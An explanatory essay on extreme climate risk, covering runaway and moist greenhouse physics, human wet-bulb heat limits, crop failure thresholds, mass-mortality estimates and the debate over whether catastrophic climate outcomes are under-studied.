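In 2009 the climate scientist James Hansen warned that burning all the oil, gas and coal reserves would bring a substantial chance of a runaway greenhouse, and that burning tar sands and tar shale as well would make it "a dead certainty". He called the result the Venus syndrome. Goldblatt and Watson, who study planetary atmospheres, wrote their review partly to assess this warning.

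They begin by correcting a common mistake. Many people picture a runaway greenhouse as the familiar cycle of heat and water vapour, repeated until the oceans boil. But a warmer planet also radiates more energy to space. In today's climate that extra radiation brings the planet back into balance at a somewhat higher temperature. Modellers had found by 1967 that vapour amplifies warming without making it endless. A runaway can start only if the planet loses the ability to radiate more as it warms, which could happen as follows:

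1. The surface warms and water evaporates. With an average surface temperature of 47°C, compared with about 16°C today, vapour would make up a tenth of the air near the ground.
2. Vapour absorbs infrared radiation, so less heat escapes directly from the ground. Most of the radiation that reaches space comes from higher up, where there is little vapour left above to block it.
3. In air that is mostly vapour, the temperature at that height stops depending on the temperature of the ground. Vapour condenses at a particular temperature for each pressure, and this fixes the temperature of the upper layers. Further evaporation only adds more gas underneath.
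4. Because the temperature of the radiating layer no longer changes, neither does the amount of energy it sends out. The planet has reached a maximum of about 300 watts for each square metre of its surface.
5. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than this, it cannot get rid of the excess. It keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated and the surface is at about 1,100°C. Rock that hot radiates at shorter wavelengths, which vapour lets through, and the planet is in balance again.

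Venus probably went through this. It receives nearly twice as much energy from the Sun as Earth does, which would have put it over the limit at some point. Sunlight then split the water vapour, and the hydrogen escaped to space. As evidence, Goldblatt and Watson cite the fact that Venus has about a hundred times as much deuterium relative to ordinary hydrogen as Earth does. Deuterium is a heavier form of hydrogen and escapes less easily, so a larger share of it stayed behind. They expect the same to happen to Earth in about 2 billion years, as the Sun grows brighter.

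### Why carbon dioxide is unlikely to start one

Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, 60 below the limit. Carbon dioxide can make the surface much hotter, but it does little to close that gap because it slows the escape of heat without adding energy. The surface warms until the planet again emits the 240 watts it absorbs. In the calculations that Goldblatt and Watson review, the planet stays below the limit even with carbon dioxide at 100 times today's total air pressure.

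A runaway would therefore require the planet to absorb more energy, for example because of a brighter Sun or a darker surface. Heat released by energy use would also count towards the limit, so AI-driven industry could cause extreme heat in a way that carbon dioxide can't.

Goldblatt and Watson checked whether a darker Earth could make up the difference. Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it. They calculated that to reach the lowest estimate of the limit, 285 watts, it would have to reflect only 16 percent, and so absorb another 45 watts. Turning all land into ocean, which is darker, would add about 5 watts and removing every low cloud would add about 25, so the two together would fall about 15 watts short.

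They conclude that people almost certainly cannot cause a full runaway by adding carbon dioxide, but they decline to rule it out. Their doubts concern the behaviour of hot, steamy air, which scientists have never been able to observe on Earth:

- **Humidity.** If the air over the tropics were saturated with vapour, that region would already be in a local runaway. Columns of dry air let its heat escape. How those columns would change on a much hotter planet is very poorly understood.
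- **Clouds.** Low clouds mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, while high clouds can warm it by trapping heat. A hotter planet with fewer low clouds and thicker high ones would absorb more energy and radiate less.
- **Absorption.** Water vapour itself absorbs some sunlight, so moister air would raise the 240 watts. Meanwhile, a gas that blocked the wavelengths that vapour lets through could lower the limit. When they wrote, nobody had studied that possibility, and the last full calculations of the limit were more than two decades old.

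A runaway would require several of these errors to occur together and in the same direction. That seems unlikely, though it is hard to say how unlikely. Such errors are an example of what Ord had in mind when he attributed most of his 1 in 1,000 estimate to effects missing from the models.

Halstead reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He takes models to suggest that a runaway greenhouse effect would need at least 3,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, whereas Goldblatt and Watson argue that carbon dioxide alone cannot cause one at any concentration. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because recoverable fuel could not produce 3,000 ppm even if all its carbon stayed in the air.

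### Extreme heat without a runaway

A planet could become far hotter than today without crossing the radiation limit. Goldblatt and Watson take the moist greenhouse more seriously than the full runaway, and they think it is the correct physical interpretation of Hansen's warning. In a moist greenhouse, the climate is stable, but water vapour makes up a large part of the lower atmosphere and leaks into the stratosphere, the dry layer above.

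A cold region between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere now freezes out most of the water before it can rise higher. As the surface warms, that region moves up into thinner air and traps less water. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that at an average surface temperature of 57°C, the stratosphere would hold about 21 times as much water as it does now. That water could destroy the ozone layer. The planet would also lose hydrogen to space, but too slowly to matter on human timescales. The heat itself would threaten people long before the surface got that warm.

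A moist greenhouse only requires enough warming, so carbon dioxide could certainly cause one. Goldblatt and Watson cite a 1986 study that put the carbon dioxide threshold somewhat above 10,000 ppm, about twice the highest concentration in the table. The table's figure already assumes burning far more fuel than people can probably extract.

The threshold is less certain than that margin suggests. It comes from a model in which carbon dioxide was the only greenhouse gas apart from water vapour, and other gases or changes in cloud cover could add to the warming. Some models also have more than one stable climate for the same conditions, so the planet might jump to a hotter state instead of warming smoothly. Goldblatt and Watson suggest that rising climate sensitivity could be a warning sign, but they are not confident that scientists would notice in time that the threshold was near.

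A loss of low clouds could cause temperatures to jump at a much lower carbon dioxide concentration. Halstead reports that in some models, clouds change rapidly once the concentration passes 1,200 ppm, adding 8°C within years to decades. The planet would already have warmed by about 5°C, for a total of 13°C. Researchers haven't studied the effects of such heat, but Halstead finds it plausible that hundreds of millions of people would die. Survivors would be stuck in an extreme greenhouse climate for millennia.

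At 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide, the air would hold about 1.6 trillion more tonnes of carbon than it does now. If oceans and plants kept absorbing about half of emissions, people would need to burn about 3.3 trillion tonnes to reach that level, slightly more than the highest estimate of recoverable fuel. If oceans and plants absorbed a smaller share as the planet warmed, 3 trillion tonnes could be enough. Halstead thinks it is now difficult to come up with a plausible scenario that gets there. The new High pathway supports his view, because its total emissions between 2024 and 2100 are about a third of the carbon dioxide that burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would release. The cloud result is therefore a serious reason not to burn all recoverable fuel, but it adds little to the risk on the path the world is now following.

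Some researchers fear that feedbacks could drive warming on their own much sooner. On this view, often called "Hothouse Earth", warming of 2 to 4°C would set off a chain of changes that makes the planet far hotter whatever people then do. Halstead argues that neither the models nor the record of past climates supports the strongest version, in which the planet becomes uninhabitable. He accepts that passing some thresholds could do great damage, and that there may be others nobody has found.

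### What past hot periods show

The distant past provides evidence about runaway warming that doesn't depend on models of future clouds. According to Halstead, global average temperatures have several times reached 17°C or more above today's, but no runaway followed, and the oceans and life survived. The Sun was only slightly dimmer in those periods. It has brightened by about 30 percent over roughly 4.5 billion years, so during the hot early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, it was well under 1 percent dimmer than now.

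This is rather strong evidence against a runaway at the temperatures fossil fuels could produce. If the physics of moist air made Earth unstable at 7°C or 10°C of warming, a runaway should have happened during one of those earlier hot periods. This is weaker evidence against a sudden loss of clouds, because a planet could warm abruptly that way, stay hot for millennia, and cool again without losing its oceans.

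It is also much weaker evidence about living things. Some life could survive in conditions far too harsh for people or their crops. Halstead finds that hot or rapidly warming periods since the start of the Cretaceous, 145 million years ago, were not associated with ecological disaster, but that earlier ones were. He discusses a theory that the earlier disasters were due to ecological and geographical conditions specific to that time, when the continents were joined in a single landmass called Pangaea. If that theory is right, the more recent periods are a better guide to the effects of warming today.

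The other difference, which Ord also raised, is that today's warming may be faster than any before. Plants and animals would have less time to move or adapt, so a temperature that species tolerated when it was reached over many thousands of years could do much more damage if reached in two centuries. The speed of warming hardly affects the radiation limit, which depends on how much energy the planet absorbs and how moist its air is. Past warm periods are therefore better evidence that Earth would keep its oceans than that its inhabitants would cope well.

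## Whether people could live on a much hotter Earth

Earth could become too hot for people without losing its oceans. Those who expect humanity to survive extreme warming mainly cite people's ability to adapt. They argue that some land would stay cool enough to live on, some food would still grow, and people elsewhere could shelter from the heat. A single region with enough food and either bearable weather or reliable shelter could be enough to prevent extinction.

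### Why the body overheats

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose it to the surroundings. When the air is cooler than the skin, much of the heat escapes directly. In hotter air, people depend on the evaporation of sweat, which is slower when the air is humid. Scientists therefore often measure dangerous heat by wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer whose bulb is wrapped in wet cloth and cooled by evaporation. According to Penn State's *Humans can't endure temperatures and humidities as high as previously thought*, a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C corresponds to an air temperature of 35°C at 100 percent humidity, or about 46°C at 50 percent humidity.

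Sherwood and Huber (2010) argued in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* that nobody can adapt to a wet-bulb temperature above 35°C. The body's core stays near 37°C in every climate, and the skin has to be cooler, normally 35°C or below, for heat to flow outwards. Once the wet-bulb temperature exceeds skin temperature, the skin cannot lose heat to the air, no matter how wet or well ventilated it is. The body then warms from the heat it produces, and a core temperature of 42 to 43°C is lethal.

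People can store heat for a few hours if they have time to recover afterwards. But in extreme humid heat they can recover little overnight, because the wet-bulb temperature typically falls only 2 to 3°C below its daytime peak.

The 35°C limit is generous because, as Sherwood and Huber point out, it applies to someone who is naked, soaked with water, out of the sun, in a gale, and not working.

### How much warming would reach the limit

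Sherwood and Huber found no wet-bulb temperature above 31°C anywhere in weather data for 1999 to 2008. In most places the yearly peak was similar, usually 26 to 27°C. Deserts have hotter air, but it is so dry that their peaks are no higher than those of the humid tropics. Summer heat waves in the eastern United States and China reach about the same level. The peaks are probably similar because very warm, moist air is buoyant, so it rises and forms storms, which cool the air near the ground.

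This ceiling would rise as the planet warmed. In their climate model, yearly peaks rose by 0.75°C for each degree of global warming, because the peaks follow temperatures in the tropics, which warm more slowly than the rest of the world. So, roughly,

future yearly peak ≈ present yearly peak + 0.75 × global warming.

A place that now peaks at 30°C would reach the 35°C limit after just under 7°C of warming, and a typical place that peaks at 26.5°C would reach it after a little more than 11°C. Sherwood and Huber similarly expect the first small zones beyond the limit to appear at about 7°C of warming, and they expect such zones to include the places where most people now live at 11 to 12°C. They measured warming from the start of this century, so the figures would be nearly a degree higher relative to pre-industrial times.

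Later research suggests the first breaches will come sooner. Weather stations in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates have already recorded wet-bulb temperatures above 35°C, for an hour or two at a time. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* cites newer models in which such temperatures occur occasionally around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia at 3 to 4°C of warming. These places are the closest to the limit, and a few days above it there would not make most of the world uninhabitable.

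### Lower limits in the laboratory

In *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*, Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2021) tested on people the limit that Sherwood and Huber had derived from physics. They recruited 24 adults aged 18 to 34, who each swallowed a capsule that measured their core temperature and transmitted it by radio. The participants, in T-shirts and shorts, then pedalled in a climate chamber with about the effort of ordinary daily activity.

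After half an hour, the researchers began raising either the humidity or the temperature a step every five minutes. They continued until the participant's core temperature, which had been steady, started to climb and kept climbing. In three versions of the test, they held the air at 36, 38 or 40°C and made it more humid. In the other three, they held the moisture in the air constant and raised the temperature.

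Every participant's core temperature began to climb before the wet-bulb temperature reached 35°C. In humid air, this happened at an average wet-bulb temperature of 30.6°C. In hot, dry air, the averages were lower, between 25.8 and 27.8°C. Participants in dry air gained more heat from the air than they could lose by sweating, and they did not sweat more to compensate. Vecellio and colleagues concluded that no single wet-bulb limit can apply to every climate.

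These limits mark the point where the body starts to lose control of its temperature, which is well short of death. The chamber had little wind to help sweat evaporate and no sunshine to add heat. All the tests took place in Pennsylvania, so people used to tropical heat might do somewhat better. Older people would probably do worse.

Two later experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether the method is sound. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) used a similar test to find the limits of 12 volunteers, which averaged about 32.3°C. They then kept each volunteer in steady conditions for up to nine hours, once above that person's limit and once below it. At about 33.7°C, core temperatures rose fast enough to reach the level of heat stroke within 10 hours. At about 30.9°C they still rose, but so slowly that heat stroke would have taken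 more than a day.

Wang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Humidity Ramp Protocols Systematically Underestimate Human Heat Tolerance Limits* that five-minute steps are too fast. A body needs hours to adjust after the air changes, so during quick steps its temperature can seem to be rising uncontrollably when it would have levelled off. They tested 26 young adults at 42°C with both quick and hourly steps, and the quick steps gave a limit about 3.5°C lower. Results from other volunteers, who spent long periods in steady conditions, matched those from the hourly steps. If the same correction applied to the Pennsylvania limit for humid air, that limit would be about 34°C.

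Both teams checked their results with long exposures and came to opposite conclusions, so the question is open. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* (Xu, Rioux and colleagues, 2024) provides some independent evidence. It used a computer model of the body to calculate the heat and humidity a nearly inactive person could stand for six hours without dangerously overheating. The limits ran from 34°C at 95 percent humidity to 50°C at 5 percent, or wet-bulb temperatures of roughly 33°C and 21°C. The true wet-bulb limit for a healthy young person in humid shade is therefore probably between 31 and 34°C, but it is much lower in dry heat.

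Forecasts depend heavily on which limit is used. Vecellio, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Greatly enhanced risk to humans*, applied the Pennsylvania limits to climate projections. They found that at 4°C of warming, 2.7 billion people would each year spend the equivalent of at least a week of eight-hour days beyond the limit. Total exposure was nearly 200 times what the 35°C limit gives. If Wang and colleagues are right, much of this difference comes from a flaw in the Pennsylvania test.

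Even on the lower limits, the heat in these places would be beyond what people can survive for only part of the year. The worst of the major cities listed is Al Hudaydah in Yemen, which would be beyond the limit for about 2,400 hours a year at 4°C of warming, or a little over a quarter of the time. Delhi would have about 560 such hours and New York 23. This heat would be a very serious danger to health, but people who could shelter from it could go on living there.

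### Where people could live at 10°C of warming

Warming of 10°C is slightly more than Halstead's pessimistic figure for burning all recoverable fossil fuel, which is itself unlikely to happen. By the formula above, 10°C of warming would raise yearly peak wet-bulb temperatures by about 7.5°C.

| Kind of place | Yearly peak now | Yearly peak after 10°C of warming | Below 35°C all year? | Below 31°C all year? |
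|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the most humid hot places | 30°C | 37.5°C | No | No |
| Typical lowland in the tropics or humid mid-latitudes | 26.5°C | 34°C | Just | No |
| Cool highland | 23°C | 30.5°C | Yes | Just |

Any place that now peaks below 27.5°C would stay under 35°C all year. These places would include highlands at most latitudes, such as much of the Andes and the Ethiopian plateau, and probably large parts of Canada, northern Europe and Russia. South Asia, the Persian Gulf coast and many other humid lowlands would exceed 35°C every year. Sherwood and Huber describe 10°C of warming as a "near-halving of habitable land".

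They did not estimate how many people the remaining land could hold, but they reported that 58 percent of people in 2005 lived where the yearly peak was at least 26°C. The other 42 percent lived in cooler places, where the peak would rise to 33.5°C at most. If the share is the same today, roughly 3.5 billion people already live on land that would stay under 35°C.

Food shortages would probably reduce that number a great deal. If the cooler land could feed only a tenth of the people who now live there, it would support 350 million, and if it could feed only a hundredth, 35 million. These fractions are arbitrary, but they show how bad harvests would have to be before heat and hunger together threatened everyone.

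If the limit is 31°C, only places where the wet-bulb temperature now peaks below about 23.5°C would stay under it. The formula also underestimates future heat in the far north, which warms faster than the tropics. In the simulation that Sherwood and Huber treat as equivalent to 10°C of warming, even Siberia has wet-bulb peaks above anything in today's tropics. The land that stayed safe all year would then be mostly high mountains and cool coasts, and nobody seems to have worked out how many people it could support. But people don't need to live where the air is safe all year if they can shelter on the dangerous days.

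### Sheltering from the heat

Wet-bulb temperatures in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, have regularly exceeded 30°C since 1970. The young adults in Pennsylvania began to overheat at about that level. Halstead quotes a former resident of Dhahran who slept through the summer days and went out at night. School buses had air conditioning and stopped outside each child's house. The oil company that ran the resident's housing compound kept air-conditioning repair crews on call around the clock.

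The harm a given temperature does depends heavily on preparation. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that the European heat wave of 2003 killed people at wet-bulb temperatures below 28°C. Halstead adds that a similar heat wave in 2005 killed far fewer. He also found little sign of deaths from the brief wet-bulb readings above 35°C in Pakistan and the Emirates, though poor records could partly explain this.

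Sherwood and Huber doubt that air conditioning could protect most of humanity. They expect that billions of people could not afford it, that it would not protect outdoor workers or most livestock, and that a power failure could kill the people who depend on it. Their doubts seem reasonable, since fewer than a tenth of households in South Asia have air conditioning. These are reasons to expect a vast number of deaths, but they do not apply to a rich community with its own power supply or to people who already live somewhere cooler.

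Other mammals have survived great heat without any technology. Sherwood and Huber estimate that when the world was perhaps 10°C warmer, tens of millions of years ago, wet-bulb temperatures reached up to 36°C in the hottest places but usually peaked at 32 to 33°C. That left most land tolerable for mammals, especially those with body temperatures near 39°C. Several major groups of larger mammals then weighed about a tenth as much on average as they did in later, cooler periods. This might be because small bodies shed heat more easily, though food supply might also explain the difference. People could not evolve smaller bodies within a few centuries, so the comparison is only moderately reassuring for them.

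### Growing food

People in a cool refuge would still need to grow food, and researchers have studied the effects of extreme warming on crops much less than its effects on the human body. They have a fair amount of evidence on crops at lower levels of warming. Halstead cites a comparison of several methods, which found that each degree of global warming cuts average yields by 7.4 percent for maize, 6.0 percent for wheat, 3.2 percent for rice and 3.1 percent for soybeans. At 5°C of warming, a straight-line extrapolation gives losses of about 15 percent for rice and soybeans, 30 percent for wheat and 37 percent for maize.

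Those figures assume that farmers do not adapt, that nobody breeds better crops, and that plants gain nothing from the extra carbon dioxide. For 6°C of warming, the few available models suggest losses of 20 to 50 percent. Halstead thinks harvests could still be larger than today's, because yields have at least tripled in the past 60 years and 6°C of warming would take a long time. That conclusion assumes that farming keeps improving while the climate gets much worse.

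Averages also don't show the risk that several harvests fail in the same year. Halstead cites a study of the four countries that produce the most maize. The chance that production falls by more than 10 percent in all four at once is close to zero today. At 4°C of warming, it would be 86 percent in any given year if maize did not become more tolerant of heat. Stored food can make up for one bad year, but it helps little if bad years become normal.

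Warming would also open new farmland. In a study of a high-emissions future, the area suitable for crops was larger in 2100 than before, with gains in Canada, Russia, China and the United States and losses in the tropics. Farmers have been moving crops for decades, and this accounts for about a sixth of the growth in world crop production since 1960.

Halstead could not find a study of how much warming would end all farming, so he made a rough estimate. Few plants that use the most common form of photosynthesis, a group that includes wheat and rice, survive temperatures that stay above 40°C. He chose ten cities in major farming regions, or in cold places that might become farmland, and estimated how much global warming would push each above 40°C for more than eight months of the year.

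| City | Global warming that would destroy the growing season |
|---|---|
| Kochi, India | 9°C |
| New Delhi, Málaga, Houston | 10°C |
| Guangzhou, China | 11°C |
| Calgary, Canada | 15°C |
| Edinburgh, Moscow | 20°C |
| Yakutsk, Siberia | 30°C |
| Shenyang, China | 31°C |

He concludes that even burning all recoverable fossil fuels would not come close to ending world agriculture, though the effects would be disastrous. He struggles to think of a realistic case in which climate change cuts food production by more than half. Unlike a nuclear winter, a hotter climate would not block the sunlight crops need, and it would bring more rain on average.

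These numbers are less certain than they look in the table. Halstead says they could be wrong by as much as 6°C either way, and that they leave out drought, pests, soil and the effect of heat on farm workers. He also converts local warming to global warming inconsistently. He treats 31°C of local warming as 15°C of global warming in Calgary but as 31°C in Shenyang, so the figure for Shenyang is probably much too high.

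A more serious problem is that heat could kill summer crops long before it made the other seasons too hot for farming. Halstead estimates that Moscow's summers would start to reach lethal temperatures after 13°C of local warming, which by his conversion for Moscow is about 8°C of global warming. At 10°C of global warming, farmers there might have to grow their crops in spring and autumn, and further north the cooler months are also dark. Farming in the north could probably continue at that level of warming, but it would be very different from farming there now, and people would have to learn it while older farming regions were failing.

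Farming would also need workers. In one projection, 8°C of warming makes outdoor farm labour almost impossible in the tropics and halves the world's capacity for such labour, if people neither move nor adapt. Machines could replace many of these workers, but only where farmers could afford them.

### The estimate of 6 billion deaths

The best-known estimate of deaths from extreme warming is much bleaker than Halstead's account. In *International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality*, Richards, Gauch and Allwood (2023) simulated a world that warms by 8 to 12°C or more by 2100. They built on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used a computer model of population, industry and resources to explore how growth might end. In their simulation, food production falls rapidly and about 6 billion people starve.

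The common objection to the simulation is that it keeps the 2020 map of where crops grow. It allows cropland to expand somewhat, but no faster when yields fall. Starving countries would presumably plough new land, and northern countries would plant fields that are now too cold. The simulation also leaves out new kinds of food production, so it probably overstates the number of deaths, perhaps by a lot.

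Some of the simulation's other assumptions instead lower its estimate of deaths. National economies keep growing while billions of people die, although mass starvation would surely wreck many of them. The simulation also counts only calories, so it misses deaths from a lack of protein or vitamins. To produce such rapid warming, Richards and colleagues sped up an existing projection that combined climate damage with improvements in farming, so technology also advances unusually fast.

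The timing matters most. The highest pathway for the next IPCC assessment leads to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, and this simulation reaches several times that in the same period. It is best read as an estimate of what would happen if extreme warming came far too quickly for people to adjust. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but the estimate is not a forecast of extinction, because more than 2 billion of the people now alive would survive.

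### What adaptation depends on

Whether people could live through extreme warming depends partly on how long they have to adapt. At the current rate of emissions, burning enough fuel to warm the planet by 7°C would take more than two centuries. That is long enough to replace nearly every building and to breed many generations of crops. If warming came from a sudden loss of clouds, as occurs in some models, there would be time for almost none of this.

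People's access to existing protections depends on wealth and energy. Irrigation is fairly cheap. Halstead points out that farmers irrigate 35 percent of agricultural land in India and 60 percent in Bangladesh, although both countries are poor by world standards. Air conditioning costs more, about $525 a year for a household in the south-eastern United States, and it fails whenever the electricity does. A country that relied on it to keep people alive would need a power grid that almost never broke down during the hottest weeks.

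Trade and open borders matter because the people and the habitable land would be in different places. About 2.2 billion people would live in India and the Indus valley, and another 800 million in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the 2050 population projections that Vecellio and colleagues used in their study of future heat. Much of the new farmland would be in Canada and Russia. Either food would have to travel south every year, or people would have to move north in numbers that no government has ever accepted. If countries banned food exports and closed their borders, billions could starve even if the world had enough food for several billion people. The wars and collapses that might follow are a separate danger, which some researchers think has been studied too little.

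Preventing extinction requires much less. A group of people large enough to sustain itself would need land that stays livable and the skills and tools to grow food there, but not world trade, open borders or air conditioning for billions. Several cool regions could each support such a group, and all of them would have to fail for humanity to die out. This is the main reason to think the direct risk of extinction is very small, and it holds even if the lower heat limits are right and Halstead's estimates for crops are several degrees too optimistic.

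"Climate change won't kill everyone" is much less reassuring than it sounds, because survival in this sense could still be horrifying. If 5 million people lived through the warming, humanity would not be extinct, but its population would be more than 99.9 percent smaller than it is today.

The survivors would also have to control the land they lived on. Studies of extreme warming assume this, because on a hot planet the cool land would still belong to some group of people, however unfairly they shared it. In an economy run by AI, people might lose that control.

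## The case that the worst climate outcomes are under-studied

Even if some people could survive extreme heat, climate change might still contribute to extinction indirectly. Researchers who make this argument say that low estimates of extinction risk reflect a shortage of research and leave out the ways one disaster can lead to another. Most of them do not claim that extinction is likely.

Kemp and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument in *Climate Endgame*. They distinguish extinction risk, the probability of human extinction, from an extinction threat, which is anything that plausibly contributes significantly to that probability. They think climate change could become an extinction threat, but they don't estimate the extinction risk.

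### Four reasons for concern

Kemp and colleagues first point out that climate change played a part in all five of the great mass extinctions of the past 540 million years, and in the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies. Carbon is now entering the air at a geologically unprecedented rate, and some research suggests that emissions could pass the thresholds that triggered past extinctions by 2100. The oceans lost much of their oxygen in several of those extinctions, and this could happen again in the longer term.

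This is good evidence that rapid warming can devastate the living world, but weaker evidence about its effect on people. Humans live on every continent and can change what they eat within a season, which few species can do. Kemp and colleagues themselves urge care in drawing lessons from past societies, because modern trade can send food to a region whose harvest has failed, although it can also spread a failure from one country to others.

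"Climate Endgame" also discusses the risk that warming could lead to wars and epidemics. Only 0.8 percent of the world's land, mostly in the Sahara, now has an average annual temperature above 29°C, and about 30 million people live there. On a fairly high emissions path, around 2 billion people would live in such places by 2070. Many of these places are in countries with unstable governments, and a few of the affected countries have nuclear weapons or laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. The map behind this claim uses today's ratings of political stability, so it shows where trouble could arise if governments do not become stronger, but not how likely war is.

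A third concern is that several systems could fail together. A cyclone might destroy a region's power lines shortly before a deadly heat wave. On a larger scale, poor harvests in several countries could lead governments to ban food exports, and countries that depend on imports might then face hunger, unrest and bankruptcy at once. Kemp and colleagues compare this to the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, which spread through connections that few people had thought dangerous.

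"Climate Endgame" gives as its last reason that a hotter climate could prevent recovery from some other catastrophe. It calls this a latent risk, because it does little harm until something else goes wrong. Suppose governments hold temperatures down by using aircraft to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, and a war or pandemic then grounds the aircraft. The particles would fall out of the air, and the warming they had masked would arrive quickly, when people were least able to cope. This seems the most plausible of the four routes to extinction, because humanity might survive either disaster alone but not both.

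Kemp and colleagues expect most deaths from climate change to come from famine, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases carried by insects and similar animals. They found little research on how bad these could get. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189, or 9 percent, discussed the more extreme effects or how one crisis could set off others. None of the 14 special reports the IPCC had published by 2022 dealt with catastrophic climate change. Kemp and colleagues blame this partly on the Paris Agreement, whose targets drew researchers towards 1.5 and 2°C of warming, and partly on scientists' fear of seeming alarmist.

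Some of the missing knowledge may already exist in other fields. Kelman (2022), in *Connecting disciplines and decades*, welcomes the call for research but points out that researchers of industrial accidents and volcanoes worked on rare, extreme events decades ago.

### Fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman gave a different reason to take improbable outcomes seriously. Each possible outcome adds its probability multiplied by its damage to the expected loss. In *Revisiting Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman compared how fast the probability falls with how fast the damage rises as outcomes get worse. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly. If the probability falls more slowly than the damage rises, the worst outcomes dominate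 the expected loss.

Suppose there are four possible disasters, each ten times as deadly as the one before. If the tail is thin, each is one-twentieth as likely as the one before, but if the tail is fat, each is one-fifth as likely. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Deaths | Chance (thin tail) | Expected deaths (thin tail) | Chance (fat tail) | Expected deaths (fat tail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
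| 1 million | 10% | 100,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 0.5% | 50,000 | 2% | 200,000 |
| 100 million | 0.025% | 25,000 | 0.4% | 400,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.00125% | 12,500 | 0.08% | 800,000 |
| Total | | 187,500 | | 1,500,000 |

With the fat tail, an analyst who left out the worst disaster because its chance is only 1 in 1,250 would miss more than half of the expected deaths.

Weitzman expects a fat tail because scientists have limited evidence about how widely outcomes could vary. If a quantity follows a bell curve and we know its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, the next value has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being more than four standard deviations above the average. If we have to estimate the standard deviation from five past values, the chance of the next value being more than four estimated standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 200, because the true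 spread may be much larger than our estimate.

In the extreme version of Weitzman's argument, the expected loss is infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. Other economists have objected that this result depends on assuming that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach destitution. If that value has any limit, the expected loss is finite, and a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending on prevention than a fat one. Weitzman later called the infinite result empirically unbelievable.

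The table doesn't rely on infinity, and the basic argument holds despite the objection. But it concerns how much to spend on prevention, and someone who accepts it can still think the worst outcome almost certainly won't happen. A fat tail in temperature needn't mean a fat tail in deaths, because deaths depend on how people respond. The temperature tail has also become thinner since Weitzman first wrote, because the IPCC has narrowed its range for climate sensitivity.

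### The dispute over neglect

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study catastrophic scenarios but deny that researchers have neglected them. Versions of one emissions path, which they call implausibly high, account for about half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's two most recent reports on climate impacts. Burgess and colleagues also object that Kemp and colleagues' map of extreme heat assumes a world that relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy in 2100.

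The planet warms by 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100 on the high path that Burgess and colleagues find more plausible. They cite projections that this would reduce world economic output by about 2 to 15 percent. Even on pessimistic assumptions about growth, income per person more than doubles in most countries by 2100. They accept that low-probability global catastrophes deserve study at these temperatures too.

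They also warn that exaggerated fears can do harm. Predictions of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy, which by their account led to as many as 100 million coerced abortions. They suspect that climate catastrophism is damaging young people's mental health, and cite a survey in which 40 percent of respondents were hesitant to have children. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, think research on the worst outcomes is needed but worry that it could make climate change seem unsolvable and discourage people from acting.

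In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues concede that emissions as high as those on the disputed paths look unlikely. But they argue that the planet could still reach the same temperatures if the climate responds more strongly to emissions than expected, or if people keep emitting for longer. Hausfather's later calculations for the years after 2100 support the second point.

Kemp and colleagues also object to how Burgess and colleagues measure neglect. A paper might use a very high emissions path only to calculate average wheat yields in 2100. Burgess and colleagues would count it as work on a catastrophic scenario, although it would not examine what governments would do if several harvests failed in one year. Both sides could be right, because researchers may have used extreme emissions too much while rarely studying how societies break down.

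The reply adds that catastrophe doesn't require extreme warming, because the risk has five layers: emissions, the planet's response to them, the resulting damage, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer independently had a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one would be

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent.

This result assumes that a failure in any single layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. But very high emissions would not be a catastrophe if the planet barely responded to them. If all five layers had to fail, the other assumptions would give a probability of 1 in 10 billion. Neither calculation is realistic, because a failure in one layer makes failures in others more likely. The 5 percent fairly illustrates how small risks add up, but it isn't an estimate, and it concerns catastrophe rather than extinction.

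### Whether the indirect routes are strong

Halstead, who struggled to get his estimate of the indirect risk above 1 in 1,000, objects that arguments about cascades would apply equally to many other problems. Badly priced water, immigration restrictions and underinvestment in vaccines also weaken societies, and their effects could also spread. If such chains let climate change add between 0.01 and 1 percentage points to existential risk, he argues, these other problems should add similar amounts. The total would then be so high that humanity could hardly have reached its present level of technology.

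This is a good objection to anyone who treats the possibility of a cascade as evidence that one is likely. It is less persuasive against Kemp and colleagues, because climate change affects every country at once, worsens as long as emissions continue, and is very hard to reverse. Few of the problems on Halstead's list share all these features. Humanity's survival so far is also limited evidence of how it would fare at temperatures that no civilisation has experienced.

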